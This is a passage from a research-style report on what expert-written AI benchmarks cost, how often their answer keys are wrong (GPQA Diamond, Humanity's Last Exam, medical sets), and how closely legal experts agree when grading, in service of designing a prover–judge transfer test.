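GPQA Diamond includes a question only if most of the outsiders answered wrongly and either both specialists answered correctly or one did while the other made a clear mistake. Of GPQA's 448 questions, 198 qualified. Luck can exclude a good question, since three outsiders guessing blindly will produce at least two correct answers about 16% of the time. It can also let in a bad question, if both specialists happen to agree with a wrong answer key.

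### Finding specialists and keeping them honest

GPQA's contributors earned almost $100 an hour on average. Rates have probably risen since. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, claimed an average of $86 an hour. Later that year, the company gave a figure of $111, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on what doctors and lawyers earn by training AI.

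The highest advertised rates are much higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, relaying a Bloomberg report, lists up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for experts in condensed matter physics. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* mentions up to $250 for a dermatologist and a $250 bonus for referring another recruit. Most people earn less. Mercor's network for lawyers advertises $60 to $150, and the average AI trainer across the industry makes about $31 an hour, according to Dagens PS.

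People with the deepest expertise usually have good jobs already, so a project like GPQA can't recruit them with pay alone and depends partly on their interest in the work. It also has to compete for them with AI companies. Mercor's chief executive told Fast Company that AI companies' demand for experts was three to four times what Mercor could supply.

Dataset papers describe fairly strict screening of contributors. For *GDPval*, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI required at least four years of professional experience, and the average contributor had 14. Applicants also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than 10% got through to write tasks for the full set. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals to write questions on law and finance. They checked résumés,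 set qualification tests and required a law degree of everyone who wrote the legal questions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese medical test similar to OpenAI's HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 scoring criteria for 5,000 conversations.

Questions written by the same specialist may be related, so a transfer test needs many writers. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) let each of its 38 contributors write no more than five tasks. With the same cap, a set of 448 questions, the size of GPQA, would need at least 90 writers.

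The specialists must also do the work themselves. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint that the company makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly because it has caught some of them using AI to critique AI. In a transfer test, copying an answer from a chatbot is worse than sloppy work, because the answer key may then contain the same mistake that the prover makes, and the scoring program will mark a judge wrong for catching it. Wang and colleagues banned language models at every stage of annotation. A transfer test should do the same, though the ban is hard to enforce when people work from home.

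### The price of one usable question

Let $h_w$ be the hours needed to write a question, $h_v$ the hours that specialists in the same field spend validating it, and $h_o$ the hours that outsiders spend on it. Let $r_w$, $r_v$ and $r_o$ be the corresponding hourly rates, and $s$ the share of questions that survive. The cost of one surviving question is then

$$C=\frac{h_w r_w+h_v r_v+h_o r_o}{s}.$$

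Each GPQA question takes roughly two hours of work, made up of 30 minutes of writing, two 15-minute validations and three 20-minute attempts by outsiders. Of 448 questions, 198 (44%) survive. The table combines these figures with three sets of pay rates. The last row applies the maximum rate advertised for physicists to the writing and validation, and Mercor's average rate to the outsiders' attempts.

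| Hourly rates | Each question written | Each Diamond question | All 198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA's own, about $100 | $200 | $453 | $90,000 |
| Mercor's 2026 average, $111 | $222 | $502 | $99,000 |
| $170 for specialists, $111 for outsiders | $281 | $636 | $126,000 |

GPQA actually cost about $120,000, or $606 for each Diamond question, compared with the $453 in the first row. One reason for the higher cost is that the outsiders took longer than 20 minutes. The 448 questions had also passed a lighter filter, and the team had to pay for the questions that failed it. At $200 each, $120,000 would pay for about 600 questions, so the true survival rate may be nearer a third than 44%. None of these figures includes the researchers' salaries.

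If a transfer test has to drop a third of the Diamond questions because a prover always or never gets them right, each of the remaining 132 costs $954 at the rates in the last row. With five judges per question, the unpaired design needs 300 questions, which would cost about $286,000 in specialists' time. With one judge per question, it needs 690 questions, which would cost about $658,000.

Extra judges are therefore much better value than extra questions. Moving from one judge to five adds about 2,500 verdicts across three provers but saves 390 questions. The saving would disappear only if judges charged roughly $150 per verdict, and 20 minutes of an outsider's time costs $37 at Mercor's average rate.

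A legal test, *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), cost less per question. Three legal experts worked on each of 872 questions about Chinese law, writing a model answer and a list of scoring criteria. Each expert earned between $44.10 and $73.50 per question. The total was about $154,000, or $237 for each of the 649 questions kept. That is 74% of the questions, a higher share than GPQA kept, partly because the researchers repaired weak criteria where they could. However, the three experts built a marking scheme together, whereas GPQA's validators had to find a hidden answer on their own, so LexRubric provides less evidence that each question has one right answer.

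Longer tasks cost far more. Wang and colleagues' contributors spent 10 to 20 hours on each of 80 professional tasks. At GPQA's rate, that would cost $1,000 to $2,000 per task, excluding review. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the scoring criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

Published budgets are not always believable. According to *ClinConsensus*, physicians needed 8 to 16 hours to write each of its 2,500 cases and another 2 to 4 to check it, and the total cost was around 1.6 million yuan. These figures imply a little over 40 yuan (about $6) an hour. The paper calls the total an order-of-magnitude figure, and unless the physicians worked for very little, either the total or the hours must be far from accurate.

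### Having experts grade every solution

Experts must be paid for each solution they grade, whereas an answer key costs the same however many solutions it scores. In the transfer test, specialists can skip solutions that end in the wrong option, because the key already shows they are wrong. That leaves 594 solutions to grade across GPQA Diamond, one per question from each of the three provers.

If a specialist needs 15 minutes to grade a solution, the same as for validating a question, each grading costs $42.50 at $170 an hour. With three solutions per question and two specialists grading each solution, the cost is $255 per question and about $50,000 for the whole set. This would add 40% to the cost of writing new questions at the same rates. Researchers who reuse GPQA Diamond pay nothing for the answer key, so grading would be most of what they spend on specialists. Each additional prover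 would add $17,000.

Fifteen minutes may be optimistic, since finding the flaw in a plausible argument can take longer than answering the question. GDPval gives a rough idea of the upper end, with tasks that take professionals about seven hours. A first review of a model's work averaged 109 minutes, or $86 at median wages, which Patwardhan and colleagues say probably understate the cost of such experienced people. They collected nine gradings per task for each model, three for each of three attempts. If every grading took as long as a first review, grading 220 tasks would cost about $170,000 per model.

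Scoring criteria like those in LexRubric and HealthBench are a compromise, because experts write them once and a model can apply them to any number of answers. But they produce a score, such as 70% of the available points, whereas a judge in a transfer test has to label a solution correct or incorrect. Researchers would need to choose a cut-off score or decide which criteria a correct solution must meet, and specialists could reasonably disagree about either.

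### Ways to save money, and what they do to the labels

Reusing existing questions saves the most money. For *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of language models in many languages, contributors received either $0.50 to $0.70 for each existing exam question they collected or co-authorship. The payment is about a thousandth of the cost of a new Diamond-style question. But models may have seen public questions in training.

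Answers that specialists have already written at work are another cheap source. *PhysicianBench* (2026) took its tasks from written consultations in which a specialist had answered another doctor's query. Eleven clinicians then checked that the tasks matched the original answers and made clinical sense. Reusing answers is much quicker than writing them from scratch, and the questions are realistic. But most of the clinicians were general physicians, and their job was to check the tasks against the specialist's answer, so they could easily have missed a mistake in the answer itself.

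The multiple-choice format saves most of the grading cost because a program can compare the chosen option with the key, but it also counts lucky guesses as correct. Researchers could estimate how common these guesses are by having two specialists grade a random sample of 100 solutions that reach the right option, for about $8,500.

A second validator for each question seems worth the money in the main test, because wrong keys make the scoring of a judge's verdicts less accurate. One validator might be acceptable for a pilot. Suppose that 20% of new questions have a wrong key, that a validator agrees with a wrong key a quarter of the time, and that a validator answers a sound question correctly 80% of the time. With one validator, 69% of the questions pass, and about 7% of those have a wrong key. With two, 52% pass, and about 2% of those have a wrong key. At $170 an hour, the second validator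 raises the cost of writing and validating each question that passes from $185 to $324. These error rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that validators err independently, which they won't if a misconception is common in their field.

Model-assisted grading is by far the cheapest way to assess written solutions. Wang and colleagues could run their whole test for about $12 with a model as grader. This kind of grading also seems reasonably accurate. In GDPval, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Akyürek and colleagues found that two of the three models they tried agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other. OpenAI checked its HealthBench grader against 60,896 physician grades on 29,511 responses, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written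 answers to medical searches. The grader scored about 0.71 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the physicians.

For a transfer test, the grader's average agreement with experts matters less than whether it favours one of the provers. GDPval's grader, itself an OpenAI model, agreed less well with experts on the work of OpenAI's more capable models, and Wang and colleagues had to choose and adjust their graders to limit favouritism. A bias towards tidy, step-by-step writing would be especially harmful. If the grader and the judge both accepted a tidy but wrong solution, the judge would be marked correct, and a more persuasive prover would look more legible. A model could still select solutions for specialists to check, provided that the specialists also grade a random sample of the rest.

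Some teams ask very little of the people who check model-written text. For *KoBLEX* (2025), a model drafted questions on Korean law, and legal experts revised or rated them. Each expert received about $75 for 80 items and an estimated two and a half hours of work, or less than two minutes per item. That is enough time to notice an obvious error but not to look up a statute. In *MRMR* (2025), which tests how well systems find documents that require expert knowledge, annotators saw the correct answer and an AI-written explanation before judging whether the answer was right. At $7 an hour, annotating and checking a question cost about $1.60. The annotators knew the explanation might be wrong, but their agreement with an answer they had just read is much weaker evidence than reaching it independently, as GPQA's validators had to.

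The other common way to save money is to hire students. *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, paid undergraduates $5 an hour and doctoral students $15 to check its material. If everyone in the GPQA process were paid $15 an hour and as many questions passed review, each Diamond question would cost only $68. In medicine, *SafeMed-R1* (2026) paid 160 physicians to review questions and answers, but 47% of them were in their first or second year of specialist training. These trainees can probably catch a wrong dose of a common drug, but they may not know when an experienced consultant would depart from the textbook.

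How much validity is lost by hiring students instead of senior specialists depends on the field. A doctoral student who works on enzymes like EcoRI every day may be a better validator for a question about them than a professor who last used one years ago. Legal and clinical judgement depend more on practice, so hiring students to save money is riskier in those fields. Researchers could measure the difference cheaply by having students and senior specialists validate the same 50 questions before deciding whom to hire for the rest.

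## Audits of answer keys in graduate science

A judge that accepts a correct solution loses credit if the answer key is wrong, and keys can be wrong even when two specialists have validated each question. Later checks of published science questions have cast doubt on between about 3% and 29% of the answers. The range is wide partly because some question sets are better than others and partly because the auditors counted different things as errors.

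### Seven doubtful keys in GPQA Diamond

The GPQA team estimates that up to 26% of all the questions it collected, including those it later left out, may be faulty. For the Diamond subset, it estimates that 74% to 100% of the questions are sound, and guesses that the true share is near the top of that range. The uncertainty arises because some specialists agreed with the question's writer for the wrong reasons, and the team never measured how often that happened.

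The closest thing to a measurement of errors in these answer keys is a by-product of the work on GPQA Diamond Plus. Specialists reviewing its worked solutions disagreed with the question's author in seven of 198 cases, or 3.5%. Recchia and colleagues marked these questions "unreliable", leaving 191 in their set. The specialists were reviewing an argument for the keyed answer, so they may have accepted some wrong keys that they would have caught by solving the questions themselves. But the question's author may have been right in some of the seven cases.

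Models' scores also suggest that Diamond has few wrong keys. The best score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3%, so that model's answers differ from the key on about seven questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, or nine questions missed. If 18% of the keys were wrong, a model could reach such scores only by giving the same wrong answer as the key on most of the 36 faulty questions. The scores are only supporting evidence, because this could happen if the model had been trained on the key or if the key contained common misconceptions.

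The GPQA team argues that a question set with mistakes can still be useful. If specialists agree with the key on 74% of questions, researchers can treat 74% as a ceiling. A rising score means that models know more science until it passes that ceiling, after which they may be getting better at predicting the question writers' mistakes. Some faulty questions also have a usable answer. The quantum computing question with the badly worded description of a state also had an error in a formula, but a physicist told the team that the intended option could still be recognised from general conditions that any right answer must meet.

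This argument works for comparing models by total score, at least until the scores reach the ceiling. By May 2026 GPQA was "clearly saturated", according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). A transfer test has a further problem. It needs solutions that the key marks as wrong, and when a strong model writes the solutions, many of those marked wrong are for questions with faulty keys.

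### Humanity's Last Exam and its critics

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, describe the selection in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). An author could submit a short-answer question only if several leading models all got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the submissions but did not have to verify the author's whole solution. They spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

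In 2025, FutureHouse audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. One of its AI agents searched the scientific literature for evidence about the answers, and independent specialists also assessed them. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that peer-reviewed literature contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

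FutureHouse puts the share of contradicted answers at 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points. That margin is hard to interpret, because a random sample of 321 questions would have a 95% margin of about 5 points, and an audit of every question in the subset would have no sampling error. The reviewers' judgement is probably a larger source of uncertainty than sampling.

The auditors assessed each answer together with its author's reasoning, but a correct answer can have bad reasoning behind it. One explanation, apparently for a question about what snakeflies eat, relied on the claim that nobody had ever found a snakefly in New Zealand. The *Encyclopedia of Insects* records that people introduced them there around 1900, though they did not become established. The explanation is therefore false, but the answer may still be correct, since such a short-lived population may have left no feeding records.

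FutureHouse blames the way the exam rewarded questions that models failed. A question with a wrong key can easily pass this test, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail. The exam's makers logged more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that models would fail, and about 13,000 (19%) succeeded. If 3% of the attempted questions had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up 16% of the questions that reached the reviewers. This calculation is simplified, since question writers could revise a question and try again, but it shows how a filter can turn a modest error rate into a serious one. Question writers also competed for prizes of $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

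The exam's makers replied with lower estimates. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve 200 questions in full. The student, the question's author and the organisers discussed any disagreement until they resolved it. After removing or revising the kinds of question that caused problems, the makers repeated the process with another 200. Their final estimate of expert disagreement for the whole public set is 15.4%. If that estimate comes from the second sample alone, its margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

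After FutureHouse's audit, "Humanity's Last Exam" reported a review of a subset of its questions in biology, chemistry and health. With several reviewers per question, about 18% were found faulty. If a question counts as faulty whenever one reviewer dissents, the figure rises to 25%, so that rule accounts for most of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29%.

| Questions | What counts as an error | Share |
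|---|---|---|
| GPQA, all collected | A specialist disagrees and describes no mistake of their own | up to 26% |
| GPQA Diamond | A specialist reviewing worked solutions disagrees with the author | 3.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only chemistry and biology | Published evidence contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology, chemistry and health | One reviewer dissents | 25% |
| The same subset | Disagreement remains after review by several experts | about 18% |
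| Humanity's Last Exam, whole public set | Disagreement remains after discussion with the author | 15.4% |

The makers have a good reason to prefer several reviewers, since in some cases only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the question. But question writers have an interest in defending their questions, and discussion until everyone agrees gives them a chance to win over a hesitant student. The makers also argue that some answers come from a contributor's own experiments and don't appear in the literature. Such answers may be correct, but they are poor labels for a transfer test if no second specialist can confirm them.

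These errors affect how to read *Trust but Verify*, which tested a prover-verifier pair on questions from this exam. The pair's high-confidence answers were marked right 77% of the time in mathematics but 50% in biology and medicine. If 18% of the biology and medicine keys were wrong and the pair never matched a wrong key, those answers were right on about 61% of the questions with sound keys. Wrong keys could then explain 11 of the 27 points between the fields, or fewer if the mathematics keys also contain errors. They explain much less of the other result, that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones by 49 points in mathematics but only 17 in biology and medicine. If 18% of the keys were wrong among both the confident answers and the rest, correcting for them would raise the 17 points only to about 21.

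### Finding suspect keys from models' answers

Specialists are expensive, so some researchers first use the pattern of models' right and wrong answers to find suspect questions. If the key lists B when the correct answer is C, strong models choose C and the scoring program marks them wrong. Weak models guess, and about a quarter of them pick B. Stronger models therefore do worse than weaker ones on this question, when they should do better.

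Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, derive their test from the common practice of summarising a model by its total score. If the total contains everything there is to know about a model's ability, they prove, the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly must have the form

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\sigma(\theta_i-z_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $z_j$ is the question's difficulty and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Every question then becomes easier as the same ability rises, so models that do well on one question should tend to do well on the others. A question that correlates negatively with the rest of the set, or with the total score, breaks this rule and goes to a specialist for review.

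Across nine question sets, up to 84% of the questions flagged in this way turned out to be faulty. Truong and colleagues also tried the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems in which earlier annotators had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. The method found faulty questions faster than simpler methods, but none of its statistics caught all of them.

The assumption of a single ability is doubtful for graduate science, since a model may know a lot of physics and little organic chemistry. Truong and colleagues show that when there are several abilities, scores on two sound questions can correlate negatively. This can't happen if the abilities tend to rise together and having more of one never makes a question harder.

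Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more flexible curve. For model $m$ and question $i$, the chance of matching the key is

$$P(y_{im}=1)=c_i+(d_i-c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m-b_i)\big).$$

Here $b_i$ is the difficulty and $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A very weak model matches the key with probability $c_i$ and a very strong one with probability $d_i$. On a sound question, $d_i$ should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with $d_i=1$ and once with $d_i=0$, and compare how well the two curves explain the answers. If the curve with $d_i=0$ explains them better, models match the key less often as they get stronger, which makes the question suspect.

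One audit covered 114 models and seven question sets, including GPQA Diamond, and flagged questions on which strong models rejected the answer key. GPT-5.4, which combined the opinions of several strong models, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong labels. Because the method selects for disagreement between strong models and the key, some agreement with a panel of strong models is built in.

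Land and Bikel did no such check for GPQA. They treated all its keys as correct, because people without expertise in the field can hardly judge them. The 95% is therefore not evidence that the method works on graduate science. The method flagged six of the 165 GPQA questions that it could fit, or 3.6%, and all six count as false alarms under their scoring rule. This share is close to the 3.5% that the specialists found for Recchia and colleagues, but the questions may not be the same. Comparing the two lists would be an easy and useful check.

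Even with a perfect fit, a flagged question might not have a wrong key. Land and Bikel note that a low $d_i$ can also come from an ambiguous question or one that is too hard for the best models. A sound chemistry question with a tempting wrong option could look like one with a wrong key. Both methods also miss wrong keys that match the answers of strong models, because those keys look correct.

### Medical questions that every model misses

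A simpler audit starts with the questions on which no model matches the answer key. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models 3,076 questions from four medical sets, and no model matched the key on 107 of them. On 94 of those 107, at least eight models gave the same answer. If the models had picked at random among the other options, we would expect that much agreement on only about 20. Either many of the keyed answers are wrong or the models tend to make the same mistakes.

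The missed questions made up 0.9% of the questions from the American medical licensing exam, 4.8% of those from Indian entrance exams and 8.4% of those in PubMedQA, where the task is to decide whether a study's abstract supports an answer of yes, no or maybe. One PubMedQA question is whether the Barthel index alone is an adequate measure of outcome in stroke patients. The key's answer is yes, but all 12 models answered no. Other missed questions had garbled answer choices, or a natural reading that led to a different answer from the key's.

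Nananukul and Kejriwal then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, review the keys. It flagged the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions, and for 60 of another 445 on which the four leading models disagreed. No clinician checked these judgements, and Claude Opus 5.5 may repeat the other 12 models' mistakes because it learned from much the same text. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore describe the questions that every model missed as deserving review, not as confirmed errors.

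Removing all 125 questions left the order of the 12 models unchanged. But faulty questions can decide the order of strong models when those models make few real mistakes. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before annotators corrected the set and the second-highest afterwards, though only about 5% of the questions were invalid.

### How wrong keys distort a transfer test

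Wrong keys have a similar effect on judges' scores. Suppose a judge accepts a share $t$ of the solutions that are really correct and a share $f$ of those that are really wrong, so that balanced accuracy is $B=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(t-f)$. Let $\alpha$ be the share of solutions labelled wrong that are really correct, and $\beta$ the share of those labelled correct that are really wrong. If the judge responds only to whether a solution is really correct, the measured balanced accuracy $B'$ is given by

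$$B'-\tfrac12=(1-\alpha-\beta)\left(B-\tfrac12\right).$$

In the simplest case, half the solutions are correct and every label has the same chance $e$ of being wrong. Then $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal $e$, and any difference between two provers shrinks to $1-2e$ times its true size. The table applies this to the invented gain from 65% to 72%, with one judge per question and the same 80% chance of detecting it.

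| Wrong labels | Measured gain | Judgements needed per prover |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7.0 points | 690 |
| 3.5% | 6.5 points | 810 |
| 5% | 6.3 points | 870 |
| 18% | 4.5 points | 1,840 |
| 29% | 2.9 points | 4,420 |

The loss is tolerable at the error rate found for GPQA Diamond, but at 18% the test needs more than twice as many questions. A researcher who switched to the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam because GPQA Diamond was too small might therefore gain very little.

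In multiple choice, a wrong key flips only some of the labels. If the key is B but the correct answer is C, the program wrongly fails solutions that end in C and wrongly passes those that end in B. It still correctly fails solutions that end in A or D. The program therefore marks nearly every correct solution as wrong, but marks only some of the wrong solutions as correct. On short-answer questions, which make up about three-quarters of Humanity's Last Exam, a wrong solution will rarely match the wrong key.

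For an accurate model, this imbalance makes the "wrong" marks unreliable. Suppose a model correctly answers 900 of 1,000 four-option questions, and 50 of the keys are wrong, spread evenly. The program marks 45 correct solutions as wrong, along with about 98 of the 100 real mistakes. So 31% of the roughly 143 solutions marked wrong are correct, while almost all of those marked correct are correct.

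A perfect judge would accept those 45 solutions and be marked wrong each time. Its measured balanced accuracy would be about 84%. If both provers were this accurate and the experimenter drew equally from the two piles, the real gain of 7 points would be measured as 4.8 points, compared with the 6.3 that the simple formula predicts.

Wrong keys can also create a false gain in legibility. Suppose the legibility tax were as large in science as in the original arithmetic experiment, with the checkability-trained prover 60% accurate and the correctness-only prover 80% accurate. Suppose also that judges read both provers equally well, accepting 70% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. Wrong keys would mark more of the more accurate prover's correct solutions as wrong, so its judges would lose more credit for accepting them. The checkability-trained prover would seem 1.4 points more legible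 if 5% of the keys were wrong, and 2.7 points more legible if 18% were. An experimenter could mistake the larger difference for a small transfer effect.

Sampling one correct and one wrong solution to every question from each prover reduces this bias. When the key lists B and the answer is C, the prover's "correct" solution ends in B and its "wrong" one usually ends in C, so both labels are backwards whichever prover wrote the solutions. The factor is then close to $1-2e$ again. If a prover never answers B, the question drops out because none of that prover's solutions match the key.

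But $e$ is now the share of wrong keys among the remaining questions, which can be much higher than in the full set. A strong prover gets many sound questions right every time, and those drop out too. Suppose that seven of the 198 Diamond keys are wrong and a prover always answers 140 of the sound questions correctly. If the other 58 questions all stay in the test, 12% of them have wrong keys, and a 7-point gain shrinks to 5.3 points. The same filter probably harmed Humanity's Last Exam.

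### Checking the keys before the judges start

The cheapest precaution is to have specialists re-examine the questions on which strong models' answer differs from the key. For nine questions, with two specialists each spending an hour per question at $170 an hour, this would cost about $3,000. The specialists should solve each question before seeing the key or the models' answer. They should finish before any judge starts work, so that nobody can drop a question because its result was inconvenient.

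FutureHouse has released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller, vetted version of its chemistry and biology subset. Vetting removes answers that the auditors found to conflict with the evidence, but it can't restore the easier, sound questions that the original filter excluded.

Checking only the disputed questions misses any wrong key that matches the models' answer, so specialists should also solve a random sample of the undisputed ones. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if all the keys in a sample of 30 are right, the true share of wrong keys could still be as high as 10%. A sample of 60 with no wrong keys would lower that limit to about 5%, at a cost of roughly $20,000.

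## Legal analysis, and grading where experts disagree

Law is a harder test of legibility transfer than graduate science because when competent lawyers disagree about an answer, there may be no single correct verdict to compare with the judge's. In chemistry, a better specialist can correct a wrong answer key.

A legal answer usually names the statutes or cases it relies on, states the rule they contain, applies the rule to the facts and reaches a conclusion. Law schools teach a similar scheme called IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion), which informed the design of *LegalBench* (2022), an early prototype of a legal reasoning test for language models. An outsider can often check the authorities and the rule against published texts. The application is harder to check, because whether a buyer acted "in good faith" depends on how lawyers and courts use those words, and they don't always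 agree. Braun points out in *I beg to differ* that much of the work of courts is settling such disagreements.

### Legal questions that have an answer key

Some legal questions avoid the problem without being pure logic puzzles like those in the law-school admission test. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 legal tasks, most of them short questions that a program can score.

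*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) draws on 340 law exams from the University of Zurich. It has 2,841 open questions and 4,696 multiple-choice questions, where the task is to pick the correct combination of statements about the law. Some have 16 options, so a blind guess is right only 6% of the time, compared with 25% on GPQA. On one group of 385 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 69% with four options to 36% with 32, although the statements were the same.

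Questions like these would give a transfer test clean labels, but a stored answer can be used to check only the conclusion. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) includes 531 short questions on German legal principles, each with a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. Models sometimes reached the right decision by misapplying the rule, or applied the rule soundly and then gave the wrong decision. Such cases were rare, but a program that compares only the yes or no would mislabel the reasoning in all of them. A lawyer has to read the reasoning to determine whether it is sound.

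### Why 80% agreement can mean little

The simplest measure of agreement between two lawyers is the share of answers on which they give the same verdict. If most answers are good, that share will be high even when the lawyers disagree about which ones are bad. Suppose two lawyers mark the same 100 answers as follows.

| | Second lawyer passes | Second lawyer fails |
|---|---|---|
| First lawyer passes | 75 | 10 |
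| First lawyer fails | 10 | 5 |

They agree on 80 answers. But each passes 85% of the answers, so if they marked at random at that rate, they would still agree on $0.85^2+0.15^2=74.5\%$. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.80-0.745}{1-0.745}\approx 0.22.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On the conventional scale, which *LAMUS* (2026) applies to a collection of American case law, 0.22 is only "fair". If the lawyers had each passed half the answers and still agreed on 80% of them, kappa would have been 0.60.

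The low figure matters for a transfer test. Suppose the second lawyer acted as the judge and the first lawyer's verdicts served as the labels. The second lawyer would accept 75 of the 85 "correct" answers but reject only 5 of the 15 "wrong" ones, for a balanced accuracy of 61%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. An outsider could hardly be expected to do better than a qualified lawyer.

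Kappa becomes unstable when almost every item gets the same rating. For that reason, *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of model-written summaries of court judgments, reports plain agreement and another chance-corrected measure alongside kappa. A better remedy is to include enough bad answers. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of models on human rights, checked its two annotators on a sample in which at least a third of the answers were bad. The annotators agreed on 82% of the answers, and kappa was 0.80. That kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a three-level scale, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 0.22.

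### How closely legal experts agree

For *LEXam*, three experts with Swiss law degrees each scored the same 50 answers to open questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Their scores differed by 1.95 points on average. The correlation between experts was 0.70, but the weighted kappa, which counts large gaps more heavily than small ones, was only 0.49. Kappa can be lower because it drops when one grader is consistently stricter than another, which doesn't affect the correlation. Fan and colleagues call this agreement substantial, though 0.49 is moderate on the conventional scale.

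Nagl and colleagues had three reviewers grade each of 45 solutions to German exam cases without knowing who or what had written them. On average, the highest and lowest scores for a solution differed by 23.9 points out of 100, or 5.2 points on Germany's 18-point grading scale. Nagl and colleagues compare this with a 2024 study by Hufeld, in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' exams and the average range was 6.47 points.

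The comparison probably understates how much graders disagreed in *BenGER*. The gap between the highest and lowest grade tends to widen as more people grade, so 23 graders should produce a much wider range than three. If grades are roughly normally distributed, the ranges imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for Hufeld and 3.1 for *BenGER*. The difference may come from harder cases or from a few reviewers with very different standards. Averaging still helps, because the mean of several reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.84, where 1 would mean no grading noise.

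For each question in the study by Akyürek and colleagues, an expert wrote between 10 and 30 criteria and gave each a weight from −10 to 10. Two experts then marked whether each criterion applied to model responses on 101 tasks in law and finance. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 for the two fields together. In a separate check, other experts agreed that 93.9% of the criteria were justified, but agreeing with existing criteria is easier than independently writing the same ones.

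| Study | Graders per answer | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, Swiss exams | 3 | 0–10 | weighted kappa 0.49 |
| Nagl and colleagues, German exam cases | 3 | 0–100 | average range 23.9 points |
| Hufeld, German beginners' exams | 23 | 0–18 | average range 6.47 points |
| Akyürek and colleagues, law and finance | 2 | criterion met or not | kappa 0.59 |

Expert agreement seems no easier to reach in medicine. Akyürek and colleagues' experts scored 0.813 against each other on macro F1, another measure of agreement, and the paper notes that this is higher than the figures OpenAI reported for HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Agreement in medicine also depends on what the graders have to decide. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared a panel of models with a human consensus on replies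 to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.74 overall, but ranged from 0.34 on the criterion "Embellishes" to 0.97 on "No Referral". Graders can usually see from the text whether a reply refers someone to help, but they need judgement to decide whether it embellishes a delusion.

In law, too, graders agree better when each decision is small or has a reference text. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.88 between people marking answers to questions about statutes, for which official answers existed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how researchers grade open legal answers, cites a study in which lawyers' agreement on correctness rose from 0.77 to 0.88 when they assessed answers point by point. Agreement was lower in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), where two of the paper's legally trained researchers judged whether French courts had applied an article of law without citing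 it. They agreed on 66.6% of 1,015 cases, a kappa of 0.33. The paper links the disputed cases to the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between the settled core of a legal concept and its uncertain edge.

Rubrics don't always help, though. *SoK* also lists a study in which attorneys assessed model outputs written at three levels of quality. When the attorneys compared outputs in pairs, their rankings had a correlation of 0.91, apparently with the intended order, but when they scored outputs against a rubric, the correlation was only 0.15. A transfer test in law could therefore give the judge a sound and a flawed answer to the same question and ask which is better. Lawyers would then have to agree only on which answer is better, not on what counts as a pass.

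Many legal studies can't measure disagreement between experts. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), one attorney reviewed the immigration conversations and another reviewed the foreclosure ones, so we don't know how much a second attorney would have disagreed with either of them. The attorneys also saw the researchers' labels beside each conversation, which could have biased them towards those labels.

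### Three examiners and an omitted section

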